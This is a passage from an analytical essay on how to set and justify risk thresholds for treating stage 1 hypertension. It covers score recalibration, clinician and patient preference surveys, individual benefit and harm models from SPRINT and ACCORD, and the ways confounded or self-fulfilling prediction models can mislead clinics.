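Matching a new cut-off to the old one does not necessarily preserve the value judgement behind the old number. Suppose the 2017 panel meant that treatment becomes worthwhile at a 10% chance of a heart attack or stroke. In Diao and colleagues' data, a PCE risk of 10% corresponds to only about 4.3% on the newer score. If the newer score is right, many patients just above the old cut-off never had the risk meant to justify treatment, and the panel should recommend treating fewer people. Diao and colleagues lean this way, arguing that the rationale for the existing thresholds does not depend on which equation a doctor uses. But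 if the panel used 10% as shorthand for "people like those in the trials", the priority is to keep treating similar people, and matching is the right method. The published summaries fit this second reading better.

A threshold borrowed from a trial may not mark the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile, because researchers choose entry criteria partly to make sure that enough events occur to give an answer. A trial that enrols people at 15% risk can show that treatment works at that level, but not that it stops being worthwhile at 14%. Similarly, evidence of net benefit above 7.5% is compatible with a threshold of 5%. To find where benefit and burden balance, somebody has to judge how bad the burden is, and none of the summaries reports that anyone did.

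Matching the total number of eligible people also obscures who gains and who loses eligibility. Metlock and colleagues estimate that about 523,000 people gained eligibility, 88% of them women, with an average age of 64. About 101,000 lost it, 87% of them men, with an average age of 55. HCN's *Guideline Reclassifies 11% of Patients with Stage 1 Hypertension* covers an analysis in which a different group lost eligibility, about 240,000 women aged 65 to 68 who did not smoke. The old guideline recommended treating them because of their age, but Metlock and colleagues do not include that rule in their list of criteria.

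Grobman, Wang and Ngige (2026), in *Hypertension treatment and risk of cardiovascular disease or mortality across risk equations*, analysed 1,794 SPRINT participants. Intensive treatment roughly halved cardiovascular events among those at high risk on both scores (hazard ratio 0.46), but made no detectable difference among the 119 people at high risk only on PREVENT or the 89 at high risk only on the PCE. Grobman and colleagues conclude that the change of score is neutral. That seems too strong, because they also report that these small groups had few events, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

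### Why 10% in one country is not 10% in another

European and British guidelines also use a risk score when blood pressure alone does not determine whether to treat a patient. The European rules in the table come from the European Society of Cardiology (2024), and the British ones from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

| | United States | Europe | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
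| Score | PREVENT | SCORE2 | QRISK3 |
| Events counted | Heart attack, stroke, heart failure | Heart attack, stroke, cardiovascular death | Coronary disease including angina, stroke, mini-stroke |
| Blood pressure range where the score matters | 130–139/80–89 | 130–139/80–89 | 140–159/90–99 |
| 10-year risk for starting a drug | 7.5% | 10%, or 5% with certain other risk factors | 10% |
| Drugs whatever the score | From 140/90 | From 140/90 | From 160/100 |

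The European and British thresholds apply to different patients and different events, although they look the same. A Briton at 145/92 with a risk of 6% and no other condition falls below the British threshold, while a European or American with the same reading qualifies for treatment without a risk score.

NICE's approach also differs in weighing costs. In 2019 it lowered its threshold from 20% to 10%. *Cost-Effectiveness of Initiating Pharmacological Treatment in Stage One Hypertension*, a British modelling study, supports 10% and finds considerable uncertainty about the benefit below it. In the model, treating everyone in the British stage 1 range was cost-effective in most age and sex groups, but not in women under 60. According to the study, treatment would be better value where strokes and heart attacks cost more relative to the drugs, as in the United States. A threshold based on cost-effectiveness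 therefore depends on one health system's prices, and another country would have to recalculate it even if its people had the same values.

Different scores can also classify the same patients differently. *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention* applied nine scores to one group of Lithuanians with no cardiovascular disease. SCORE2 classed 67% as eligible for a statin, QRISK3 about 39%, the PCE 38% and an Australian score 3%.

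Machine-learning scores have the same problem. *Incorporating longitudinal history of risk factors into atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk prediction* describes a deep-learning model that uses a patient's past readings as well as the latest ones. The researchers kept the 7.5% cut-off that American doctors use for statins but replaced the PCE with their model. Of 1,213 people eligible under the PCE, 405 lost eligibility, and 19 of those 405 (4.7%) had an event within ten years. Dropping them was correct on average if 7.5% is the right threshold, but if it was right only because the PCE overestimate risk, using the model would deny statins to people the guideline writers wanted to treat. The data can't be used to tell which is true, because that depends on what the guideline writers meant by 7.5%.

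A clinic replacing PREVENT with a machine-learning score therefore has two defensible ways to set its threshold. It can use its own patients' data to find the threshold on the new score that corresponds to 7.5% on PREVENT, and acknowledge that it is continuing an existing policy, or it can derive a new threshold by weighing benefits and harms. Reusing 7.5% in the new software without doing either leaves the threshold unjustified.

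### What doctors say and what they do

Steel (2000), in *Thresholds for taking antihypertensive drugs in different professional and lay groups*, asked English hospital consultants, general practitioners, practice nurses and members of the public whether they would take blood pressure drugs themselves. The questionnaire varied the number needed to treat (NNT), meaning how many people must take the drugs for five years to save one life, from 12 to 250. The highest NNT accepted was 100 for the median consultant, 50 for the median general practitioner, and 33 for both the median nurse and the median member of the public.

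Someone who would accept a number needed to treat (NNT) of at most 33 wants three times as much benefit as someone who would accept up to 100. If the drugs prevented a quarter of deaths, the median limits of 100 for consultants, 50 for general practitioners and 33 for nurses would correspond to action thresholds of 4%, 8% and 12% for the five-year risk of dying. Steel put the actual NNT for people aged 60 or over at about 50, so a typical consultant would take the drugs, a typical general practitioner would be undecided, and a typical nurse would decline.

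Steel's survey is small and old, and its question was hypothetical. Of 217 people, 149 replied, including 58% of the public sample. The difference between the groups is still hard to attribute to chance (P = 0.003), but the exact medians are less reliable because answers seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked. Lewis, Robinson and Wilkinson (2003), in *Factors involved in deciding to start preventive treatment*, interviewed four general practitioners, four nurses and 18 lay people in Liverpool about a tablet that prevents heart attacks. They asked how many people in 100 had to benefit over five years, without offering a list of options. The doctors wanted 5 to 10, whereas Steel's median general practitioner had accepted 2, and some lay people wanted as many as 99. One doctor's answer changed from 20 to 5 during the interview, apparently without the doctor noticing.

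A newer German survey builds on Steel's, although it concerns osteoporosis. van der Keylen, Zeschick and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment thresholds and minimal clinically important effect sizes of antiosteoporotic medication*, asked 114 physicians and 140 lay people at what 10-year risk of a broken hip they would prescribe or take a bisphosphonate, a drug that strengthens bone. The physicians' median was 30% and the lay median 60%. (The German guideline also uses 30%, so some physicians may have been remembering rather than judging.)

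The same physicians wanted the drug to cut a 32% risk by at least 17 percentage points before they would prescribe it. They estimated that it cuts the risk by 12 points, so by their own standard they should not prescribe it. Trials in people who had already had a fracture suggest a reduction of about one point over three years. The survey reached respondents through personal contacts and forwarded emails, so the medians may not hold for German doctors generally. But any clinic polling its staff should expect some answers to rest on wrong beliefs about the drug.

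Doctors' behaviour is another possible source. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that the thresholds clinicians name do not match the ones at which they treat. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, measured this gap for injections that prevent blood clots in hospital patients. They surveyed 214 physicians and examined the records of 47,889 patients. The median physician called a 5% risk of a clot high, but half of patients were getting the injections at a predicted risk of 1.25%.

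Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, show how to extract such a figure from records. They took 4,705 Stanford patients who had a cholesterol test between 2009 and 2013 and had neither diabetes nor known artery disease. For each one they calculated the PCE risk and checked whether a doctor prescribed a statin within 180 days. They then fitted a curve:

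chance of a statin = logistic(b₁ × log(risk) + b₂)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and b₁ and b₂ are estimated from the data. Patel and colleagues took two risk thresholds from the fitted curve. The probability of getting a statin reached 50% at a risk of 23.0%, which they treat as the point where doctors are collectively indifferent. It reached 22.2%, the share of all patients who got a statin, at a risk of 3.6%. They say the lower threshold has no basis in decision theory but may be a useful reference point.

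The gap between 3.6% and 23.0% is probably more informative than either number. The two figures imply a b₁ of about 0.68, so doubling a patient's risk raised the odds of a statin prescription by only about 60%. About 32% of patients would get a statin at 7.5% risk, the cut-off that the guideline later adopted, and about 36% would at 10%. These doctors had no shared threshold, not even an approximate one. The 50% prescribing rate at 23% risk could mean that every doctor was undecided at that level, or that one group nearly always prescribed and another rarely did.

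Current practice is a reasonable candidate for the standard because it reflects side effects, costs and patients' wishes that no formula includes, and it is easy to measure. Patel and colleagues suggest using it as a reference before a clinic deploys a model and for monitoring afterwards. At Stanford, the 50% point moved only from 23.0% to 23.7% after the PCE appeared in 2013, so the new score seems to have changed practice little.

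Patel and colleagues warn that doctors may not know the latest evidence or may treat some groups worse than others, and that a threshold learned from their decisions could make those habits permanent. Outside pressure also affects practice. Mittman and colleagues note that hospitals have spent decades under quality measures that favour clot prevention, which may be why their doctors treat patients whose risk is far below what they call high. In hypertension, clinics often want a score because they think they are missing patients or leaving them undertreated, and a threshold copied from their records would repeat those omissions. Current practice is therefore better used as a comparison than as the source of a threshold. If a proposed threshold is far from what doctors now do, someone should be able to explain why.

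### What patients want

People's willingness to take a blood pressure drug depends greatly on whether they think they are ill. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disease risk perception, health intervention intention and their influencing factors*, surveyed 1,050 adults in Chengdu, China. Among those with hypertension, 68.3% were willing to take medication. Among those with prehypertension (120–139/80–89 mmHg in China), only 10.4% were, although 66.9% would change their diet.

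The Chinese prehypertension range contains the whole of American stage 1, where the 7.5% threshold applies. Using a threshold there means asking people to take a daily tablet for something that many of them would not consider a disease. The 10.4% does not predict what Americans would do, though. It came from a convenience sample, people with prehypertension were 15 years younger on average, and the hypertension group included people already on treatment. Patients told their personal risk and likely benefit may also answer differently from those told neither.

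Lewis and colleagues' interviews help explain the reluctance. Seven of the 18 lay people disliked the idea of taking medicines at all, and many people preferred changing their habits to taking an imperfect drug. One worried about how knowing that a parent had "something" would affect a family. Two people, aged 78 and 88, saw no point in a benefit that was years away. But seven lay people, two nurses and a doctor thought that any benefit would justify treating very large numbers, even a million people to help one, though many of them added that the drug must be free and harmless.

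Most people who take a blood pressure drug will not have a fall or kidney injury, and the drug will not prevent a stroke for them, so their burden is mainly taking the tablet. How they feel about that affects the threshold. If one patient finds a daily tablet trivial and another finds it a constant reminder of illness, their thresholds can differ several-fold even when their risks and side effects are identical. Clinicians cannot tell how a patient feels from age, sex and blood pressure, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that asking is probably the best way to find out.

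When a clinic asks people whether they want treatment, it could shift their answers by changing the period over which it states the benefit, without telling them anything new about the drug. Almost everyone in the Liverpool interviews wanted the same benefit from ten years of treatment as from five, although twice the treatment should bring roughly twice the benefit. Guidelines quote ten-year risks, which make the benefit look about twice as large as it does in the five-year figures from most trials.

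### A procedure for setting a threshold

A clinic can avoid most of these mistakes with a spreadsheet and a couple of meetings. It should first name the action precisely enough that everyone pictures the same thing, such as "post the patient a home blood pressure monitor and ask for a week of readings" rather than "respond to high risk". It should define the outcome and the period just as precisely.

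Next, someone prepares a table showing what would happen to 1,000 patients at each of several thresholds. This table uses the same invented clinic, where 100 of every 1,000 adults have undiagnosed hypertension.

| Flag patients at or above | Monitors sent | Cases found | Cases missed | Needless monitors | Extra needless monitors per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
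| 20% | 150 | 65 | 35 | 85 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 260 | 80 | 20 | 180 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 430 | 91 | 9 | 339 | 14.5 |

Each participant reads down the final column and stops at the last row where the trade-off still seems worthwhile. A participant who would send 6.3 needless monitors to find one more case, but not 14.5, has an action threshold between 6.5% and 13.6%.

For a drug, the table should follow Lewis and colleagues in separating people who avoid an event because of treatment, those who have one anyway, and those who would have stayed well without treatment. If 1,000 people have a 10-year risk of 7.5% and treatment lowers that risk by a relative 17%, about 13 avoid an event, 62 have one despite the tablets, and 925 take the tablets for ten years but would have stayed well without them. The table should also count falls, fainting and kidney injuries over the same ten years.

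Mittman and colleagues' results show how real figures can help participants weigh benefits and harms. With no preventive injections, their model predicts 17.8 clots and major bleeds per 1,000 patients. Treating patients with a risk of 5.4% or higher means injecting 2% of those eligible and lowers the total to 17.3. A 1% threshold means injecting 25% and lowers it to 15.9, while injecting everyone eligible lowers it to 15.1. Participants can see that going from the 1% threshold to injecting everyone eligible quadruples the injections but prevents less than one more event per 1,000 patients. The total counts a clot and a bleed as equally bad, so a clinic copying this format should show them separately and let participants weigh them.

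Participants should then answer in writing, before they hear each other. The group needs patients who take blood pressure drugs, patients who have refused them, doctors, nurses, and whoever will be making the phone calls. Lewis and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of preferences left out people who had declined treatment, and that doctors usually hold more power in the consulting room. Doctors would probably hold more power in a committee too. It also helps to ask each person a second way, for instance by asking for the highest number needed to treat (NNT) they would accept, and to show them any contradiction between their answers. Even researchers can make mistakes when converting an NNT to a threshold. Mittman and colleagues report a threshold of 5.4% from their NNT question, but applying their stated method to the median answer of 50 gives about 4.3%.

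The discussion should separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If a nurse rejects a low threshold because home monitors often fail, the clinic can check its returns. If a doctor wants a low threshold because they overestimate the drug's effect, the trial results should help. Once people have corrected such errors, they answer again in private. Any remaining disagreement is probably about values, and the group should not average the answers. If half the group says 5% and half says 30%, the average is 17.5%, a threshold nobody chose.

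The result should be a range, such as 7% to 14%, with a provisional threshold inside it. The clinic can use past records to check how many patients each end would flag and whether the score beats current practice throughout the range. If it does, the exact threshold matters less than the debate over it may have suggested. Participants should also review real patients just above and just below the provisional threshold. If they would not act on most of those just above it, either the table omitted something relevant or their answers did not reflect what they would do in practice.

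Finally, before formal approval, someone writes down the action, the outcome, the period, the version of the score, the figures that participants saw, the range and the reasons for disagreement. When a new score comes out, the clinic can return to those reasons and recalculate the threshold. Without them, it can only match the new score to the old threshold, as the American panel largely did.

### One threshold or a shared decision

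Software that flags patients needs a numerical threshold. With a single threshold, two patients with the same risk get the same offer whichever doctor they see, and an auditor can check whether they did. Mittman and colleagues want guidelines to state a standard range of probabilities because, with a vague phrase like "high risk", each doctor has to choose a threshold.

A single threshold also works differently at different ages. *Can cardiovascular disease guidelines that advise treatment decisions based on absolute risk be improved?* discusses results for the 7.5% cut-off on the PCE in the Framingham Offspring study, an American cohort. The cut-off identified about 95% of the people aged 66 to 75 who had a cardiovascular event within ten years, but fewer than half of those aged 40 to 55 who did. Lowering it for younger adults would identify more of them, but would also mean treating many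 more who would have stayed well. Eaton's summary instead advises doctors to consider individual circumstances and patients' preferences, especially when risk is near 7.5%, and calls this particularly important for younger adults.

Patients just below the threshold have nearly the same risk as patients at it. The women in HCN's report who lost automatic eligibility had an average ten-year risk of 7%, so 1,000 of them would have five fewer events over ten years than 1,000 women at exactly 7.5%. Since risk rises with age, many of them will reach the threshold within a few years anyway. A patient's feelings about taking daily tablets could easily outweigh a difference that small.

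For a drug, the threshold makes more sense as the point at which a doctor raises the subject. Paul Muntner, a co-author of the AHA's statement on 7.5%, takes a similar view in the American Heart Association's *New cardiovascular risk tool could guide who needs medication* (2024), saying that doctors can advise but "patients are the ones ultimately making the decisions". Flagged patients can still refuse the drug, but someone who would have wanted it may never hear about it without a flag. This is a reason to flag from the lower end of the agreed range, so long as the clinic has time for the conversations.

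The argument assumes that patients can refuse in practice. One of the Liverpool general practitioners, asked about patients' choices, admitted that "it depends on the way you sell it". A message reading "drug indicated" puts more pressure on patients to accept treatment than one reading "discuss treatment", and a clinic that counts prescriptions as successes will prescribe more. Within the range, the software could show the patient's own figures per 1,000 without a recommendation. Above it, the doctor can recommend treatment and still accept a refusal.

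Some actions need only one threshold instead of such a range. Checking a record for a missed reading puts no burden on the patient, and someone who does not want a home monitor can choose not to use it. At the other extreme, for patients with severe frailty or a short life expectancy, Jones and colleagues recommend shared decisions about blood pressure goals but give no cut-off for when this should begin, so a clinic has to decide which of these patients the software should flag at all. The clinic should record whatever a patient decides and a date for asking again, or the software will raise the same flag at the next visit.

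## Why high risk does not mean high benefit from treatment

A cardiovascular risk score estimates a patient's chance of having a cardiovascular event, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how much the drug would lower that chance. Nobody can observe this for one person, because a patient cannot both take a drug for ten years and go without it. Trials compare groups instead, and a formula estimates one patient's benefit by applying the trials' average relative reduction to that patient's risk.

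### When risk is a good guide

If treatment gives everyone the same relative reduction in risk, the people at highest risk gain the most. With a 25% reduction, treating everyone above a 7.5% risk threshold is the same as treating everyone whose risk would fall by at least about 1.9 percentage points. If the relative reduction varies, a patient at lower risk can gain more. In an invented example, the relative reduction is 5% for a patient at 20% risk and 25% for a patient at 8% risk. The first patient gains one percentage point and the second gains two, but a 10% risk threshold would treat only the first.

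For blood pressure drugs, a constant relative reduction is a reasonable first assumption. Adler and colleagues found about the same relative benefit whatever the starting pressure. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits and risks of antihypertensive medication in adults*, pooled 52 placebo-controlled trials and found that the number needed to treat (NNT) falls as the control group's event rate rises, as it would if the relative reduction were constant.

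Trials where the average systolic pressure was 180 mm Hg or more suggest that harm may sometimes grow faster than benefit. In trials where the average was 140 to 159.9 mm Hg, 47 people had to take the drugs for three and a half years to prevent one major cardiovascular event, and there was one extra withdrawal because of side effects for every 39 people treated. At 180 or more, the number needed to treat was slightly better, at 32, but there was one extra withdrawal for every nine people. Both withdrawal figures are imprecise, and trials between 160 and 179.9 showed no clear excess. Giving up a tablet because of a cough is also much less serious than having a stroke.

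The drug formula can include this. Let the burden of treatment have a fixed part, h₀, and a part that grows by k for each unit of cardiovascular risk. Treatment is then worthwhile when

r × risk × L > h₀ + k × risk, or equivalently when risk > h₀ / (r × L − k)

If r is 25%, L is 1 and h₀ is 0.01875, the threshold is the familiar 7.5% when k is zero. If k is 0.10, so that each ten-point increase in cardiovascular risk brings extra harm worth one point, the threshold rises to 12.5%. At a k of 0.20, it is 37.5%. Once k reaches 0.25, harm grows as fast as benefit, and no risk is high enough to justify the drug.

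### Benefit and harm in SPRINT and ACCORD

Basu, Sussman and colleagues (2017), in *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment*, used records from 9,069 SPRINT participants to estimate the effect of intensive treatment on each person. They fitted two models. One predicts a cardiovascular event or death within five years, and the other predicts a serious adverse event, such as hypotension, fainting or acute kidney injury. Both contain interaction terms, which let the effect of treatment vary with traits such as age or smoking. To estimate a person's benefit, they ran the cardiovascular model once with a systolic goal below 140 mm Hg and once with a goal below 120, and took the difference. They estimated harm the same way with the other model.

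They then sorted participants into three groups by predicted benefit and, separately, into three by predicted harm. They set the cut-offs using combined data from SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, a trial of the same two blood pressure goals in people with type 2 diabetes, so the groups are not exact thirds of SPRINT participants.

| Group in SPRINT | Share of participants | Had the outcome on standard treatment | Had it on intensive treatment | Result over five years |
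|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted benefit | 25% | 11.5% | 7.3% | One cardiovascular event prevented per 24 treated |
| Middle predicted benefit | 45% | 5.5% | 4.2% | One prevented per 76 |
| Lowest predicted benefit | 30% | 3.2% | 2.6% | No clear effect |
| Highest predicted harm | 33% | 10.6% | 14.3% | One extra serious adverse event per 27 treated |
| Middle predicted harm | 58% | 5.2% | 7.6% | One extra per 41 |
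| Lowest predicted harm | 9% | 8.1% | 7.4% | No clear effect |

In SPRINT, benefit followed risk fairly closely. The people who gained most also had the most events on standard treatment, so an ordinary risk score would have found many of them. (The NNT of 76 is also shaky, since the middle group's result is just compatible with no benefit.)

In ACCORD-BP, two groups with similar cardiovascular risk had different results from intensive treatment. On standard treatment, 18.8% of the group with the highest predicted benefit had a cardiovascular event, compared with 16.9% of the group with the lowest. A clinician using a risk score would have treated these two groups much alike. Intensive treatment cut the event rate to 10.7% in the group with the highest predicted benefit, a number needed to treat of 12. In the group with the lowest, the rate on intensive treatment was 19.0%, slightly worse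 than on standard treatment, though that difference could be chance.

This is the best evidence that the benefit model adds something to a risk score, but it was a fairly easy test. Basu and colleagues recalculated the baseline risk for people with diabetes before applying the models, so they tested whether the pattern of effects carried over, not whether the original percentages did. The harm model also underestimated harm, predicting 7.3 extra serious adverse events per 100 people in its highest group when 9.7 occurred.

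Basu and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old black man without diabetes who has a blood pressure of 140/90, takes one blood pressure drug and a statin, and used to smoke. Intensive treatment lowers his predicted five-year risk of a cardiovascular event from 5.37% to 3.45%, but raises his predicted risk of a serious adverse event from 3.45% to 5.49%. Among 1,000 men like him, that means about 19 fewer cardiovascular events and 20 more serious adverse events.

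A doctor would probably recommend the lower goal after seeing only the benefit estimate, and would probably advise against it after seeing only the harm estimate. With both, the decision depends on how bad the man considers a serious adverse event compared with a cardiovascular event. Intensive treatment is worthwhile if he considers it half as bad, but narrowly not if he considers them equally bad, even before counting the extra tablets. Basu and colleagues chose not to merge the estimates into one score, because people differ in how they weigh a heart attack against kidney failure and one stroke can be much worse than another.

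A patient's predicted benefit also doesn't reliably indicate their predicted harm, since the correlation between the two was only 0.56. About 5% of SPRINT participants were in the two higher benefit groups and the lowest harm group, so the lower blood pressure goal was an easy choice for them. Another 26% were in the lowest benefit group and one of the two higher harm groups. By the same counts, about 65% could expect some benefit and some harm, like the man in the example.

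These models are more relevant to intensifying treatment than to starting it. SPRINT participants were already taking an average of 1.8 blood pressure drugs when they joined, whereas the American 7.5% threshold is for people with stage 1 hypertension who may never have taken one.

### The high-benefit approach

Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach*, proposed selecting patients by estimated benefit instead of by risk. They applied a causal forest to combined data from 10,672 participants in SPRINT and ACCORD-BP. Like an ordinary random forest, a causal forest builds many decision trees, but its trees split patients into groups with different treatment effects rather than different outcomes. Each tree uses half of its patients to choose the splits and the other half to measure the effects, so a chance difference that leads to a split does not also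 inflate the estimate. Averaging 2,000 such trees gave an estimated effect for each participant.

Under the high-benefit approach, everyone whose estimated effect is above zero gets the lower blood pressure goal. The researchers compared this approach with treating everyone whose systolic pressure was at least 130 mm Hg.

| Who gets intensive treatment | People treated | Average fall in three-year risk | NNT |
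|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated benefit above zero | 8,563 | 9.36 points | 11 |
| Systolic pressure of 130 or more | 7,943 | 1.65 points | 61 |
| Ten-year risk of 10% or more on the PCE | 8,917 | 1.91 points | 52 |

Of the people with a systolic pressure of 130 or more, 78.9% had an estimated benefit. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) repeats the main figures and presents this approach as a third strategy for prevention, alongside treating people at high risk and lowering the whole population's risk. The review also suggests reducing the forest's output to a few groups that a doctor could recognise, using cut-offs such as an age over 65 and a systolic pressure over 130. It does not test the original result in a new blood pressure trial.

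The result needs testing, because 9.36 points is hard to reconcile with the trials' event counts. Within three years, 9.3% of participants on standard treatment had a cardiovascular event, against 7.7% on intensive treatment, a difference of 1.6 points. If intensive treatment lowered risk by 9.36 points for four fifths of participants, it must have raised risk by about 30 points for the other fifth to produce an average reduction of 1.6. It would also have to prevent at least four fifths of the cardiovascular events in the group identified as benefiting, although it prevented only about a sixth of those among all participants.

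Despite the precautions against it, the most likely explanation is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns as if they were real. The researchers' calibration check gave a coefficient of 0.54 for differences between patients, where 1 is ideal, so the real differences in benefit were probably about half as large as the forest predicted.

There is also little independent evidence. The editorial *Machine learning in hypertension* describes another tool for estimating individual effects, by Oikonomou and colleagues, but it also relies on SPRINT and ACCORD-BP. SPRINT excluded people with diabetes and ACCORD-BP enrolled only people with diabetes, so no model built on these two trials can separate the effect of diabetes from other differences between them, such as how staff measured blood pressure. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa found similar results for 14,575 American adults in a national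 survey, but they did so by reweighting the trial participants to resemble the people in the survey. Nobody in the survey had been randomly assigned to a blood pressure goal, so this was not an external validation in the usual sense.

Analyses of the same trial also differ on which characteristics matter. In Basu and colleagues' main model, the benefit of intensive treatment rose with age, diastolic pressure and blood lipids, and was larger in black participants and smaller in smokers. When they chose variables by an older method, the model no longer included treatment interactions with race, lipids or smoking, and the matching harm model was much worse at ranking patients in ACCORD-BP (C-statistic 0.60 instead of 0.71). *Assessment of Risk of Harm Associated With Intensive Blood Pressure Management* focuses on smokers. Inoue cites an earlier analysis in which the effect among black participants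 depended on whether they lived alone. Some of these differences may be real, but a clinic has no good way to tell which.

Even if a causal forest estimated each patient's benefit perfectly, the threshold for treatment would need to be above zero. The estimate counts only cardiovascular events, so with a threshold of zero, a patient with a benefit of 0.01 percentage points would qualify for more drugs despite their side effects. The values behind the 7.5% threshold imply an action threshold of about 1.9 percentage points of benefit over ten years. For now, multiplying a patient's risk by the average effect from many trials is probably safer than relying on an individual estimate based on two trials.

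### Predicting harm from the drugs

The British STRATIFY models of possible harms from blood pressure drugs now cover kidney injury and abnormal blood salts, as well as falls, hypotension, fainting and fracture. *Predicting the risk of acute kidney injury in primary care* (Koshiaris, Archer and colleagues, 2023) added the kidney injury model, and *Developing prediction models for electrolyte abnormalities in patients indicated for antihypertensive therapy* added two models for abnormal blood salts.

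The model for high blood potassium (hyperkalaemia) shows how harm can rise with cardiovascular risk. A previous episode multiplied the rate of hyperkalaemia by 3.6, diabetes by 2.4 and moderately reduced kidney function by 2.1. Diabetes and reduced kidney function also raise a patient's PREVENT score. A clinic that ranks patients by cardiovascular risk will therefore move many of those most prone to hyperkalaemia towards the top of its list, which is the situation k represents in the formula.

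However, the STRATIFY models have the same limitation as a cardiovascular score. They estimate a person's risk of falling, but many frail people fall whether or not they take blood pressure drugs. The threshold depends on the extra falls that the drug causes, so setting it requires combining the predicted risk with an estimate of the drug's effect.

As an example with invented figures, suppose that over five years the drug prevents 25% of cardiovascular events and raises the risk of a serious fall by a relative 20%. Suppose also that a serious fall is half as bad as a cardiovascular event, and that taking the tablets is 1% as bad as a cardiovascular event.

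| | Healthy 60-year-old | Frail 85-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a serious fall without the drug | 2% | 30% |
| Extra risk from the drug | 0.4 points | 6 points |
| Total burden, as a share of a cardiovascular event | 1.2% | 4% |
| Action threshold (burden divided by 25%) | 4.8% | 16% |

The frail patient's threshold is more than three times as high, even though the drug and the values are the same. If the falls model underestimates risk, as the STRATIFY model did in *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls*, and the true risk is 40%, the threshold becomes 20%. Some frail patients will still be above it, especially those who have already had a stroke, so a high predicted risk of falling is a reason to redo the calculation, not to stop treatment automatically.

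The relative 20% is the least certain number in the table. In SPRINT, intensive treatment did not significantly increase injurious falls, according to Basu and colleagues, but people who volunteer for a trial are probably steadier on their feet than the patients doctors worry about most. A clinic should therefore try several values for it. If the decision changes as that value goes from 10% to 30%, the patient's view of falls and strokes is a better guide than the model.

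### How past treatment distorts the data

All these calculations start from a patient's risk without the treatment being considered. Medical records rarely show this risk, because doctors treat the people they are worried about. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines three common ways of handling this problem when building a model, all of which can mislead.

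A developer can include treatment as a predictor, as the New Zealand PREDICT study did when it modelled five-year cardiovascular risk from the records of over 400,000 people. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic pressure of 120 and takes blood pressure drugs, the model gives a risk of 11%. Changing only the answer about drugs to "no" lowers the risk to 8%. van Geloven and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to earlier high blood pressure, which the model left out. Earlier high blood pressure led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raised the risk, so the lower figure does not mean that she should stop taking them.

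The comparison also holds her blood pressure at 120 in both cases. A woman with a pressure of 120 on tablets probably had a much higher one before, while a woman with the same reading and no tablets may never have had hypertension. The drug works by lowering the pressure, so comparing the two cases at the same pressure leaves out much of its benefit. PREVENT also includes blood pressure drugs as an input, but changing that input does not show what would happen if a patient stopped taking them.

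Leaving treated patients out of the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the people doctors left untreated differ from those a doctor is now considering treating. In the New Zealand data, this approach would have given the same woman roughly the same 8%.

The remaining option is to ignore treatment and estimate risk under the care patients were getting at the time. QRISK3, the British score, does not account for statins that people started during follow-up. Someone can therefore score low partly because similar people later took a statin, and a doctor who withholds a statin because of that score may be withholding the treatment that helped keep it low. In the best-known case, a model intended to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home gave those with asthma a low risk of death because hospitals had treated them intensively.

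A hypertension clinic could repeat this mistake with its phone calls. Suppose a nurse calls every patient who has been in hospital with dangerously high blood pressure, and the calls cut their one-year risk of another emergency from 20% to 12%. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 12%. If the clinic sets its threshold for a call at 15%, the software does not flag these patients, the calls stop and the risk goes back to 20%.

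Van Geloven and colleagues propose predicting the risk under each option, such as "if we start this drug" and "if we do not". Randomised trials allow this directly, but they are often small and exclude many ordinary patients. With routine records, the developer has to identify and adjust for the reasons doctors treated some people and not others, and those reasons may not be in the record. At a minimum, the developer of a score should be able to name the treatment decision it is for and state what treatment its predictions assume.

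### Accurate models that cause harm

In the phone call example, emergencies would rise above the predicted rate, and somebody might notice. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which patients do worse but the model's discrimination stays the same or improves.

Their example is palliative radiotherapy. To spare some dying patients its side effects, a hospital treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited therefore go untreated and die sooner. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model separates them even better than before.

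Something similar could happen with support for people whose blood pressure is above goal. Suppose a pharmacist helps all 1,000 of these patients at a clinic, and a score divides them into 500 with a 70% chance of reaching their goal and 500 with a 40% chance. When money runs short, the clinic keeps the pharmacist only for the group with the better chance. In the other group, only 20% now reach their goal, so 100 more people have uncontrolled blood pressure, while the score's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

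Clinics more often give extra treatment to high-risk patients, and in that use the AUROC can mislead in both directions. In a hypothetical example, a score flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to have an emergency admission within a year, and the clinic intensifies their drug treatment.

| | Admissions among 200 flagged | Admissions among 800 unflagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clinic used the score | 40 | 40 | 0.66 |
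| Intensifying treatment helps | 24 | 40 | 0.59 |
| Intensifying treatment causes falls and fainting | 52 | 40 | 0.70 |

If treatment prompted by the score works, it prevents some of the predicted events, which lowers the score's AUROC. The AUROC rises if the flagged patients are frail and the extra drugs harm them. A manager who monitored only the AUROC would therefore withdraw a score that was helping patients and keep one that was harming them.

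Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a clinic starts using it to assign treatment, then using the model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for people on whom the change had no effect. The model is miscalibrated in the helpful row because treatment lowered the flagged patients' risk from the predicted 20% to an observed 12%. Drift can also make predictions less accurate, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that patients benefited.

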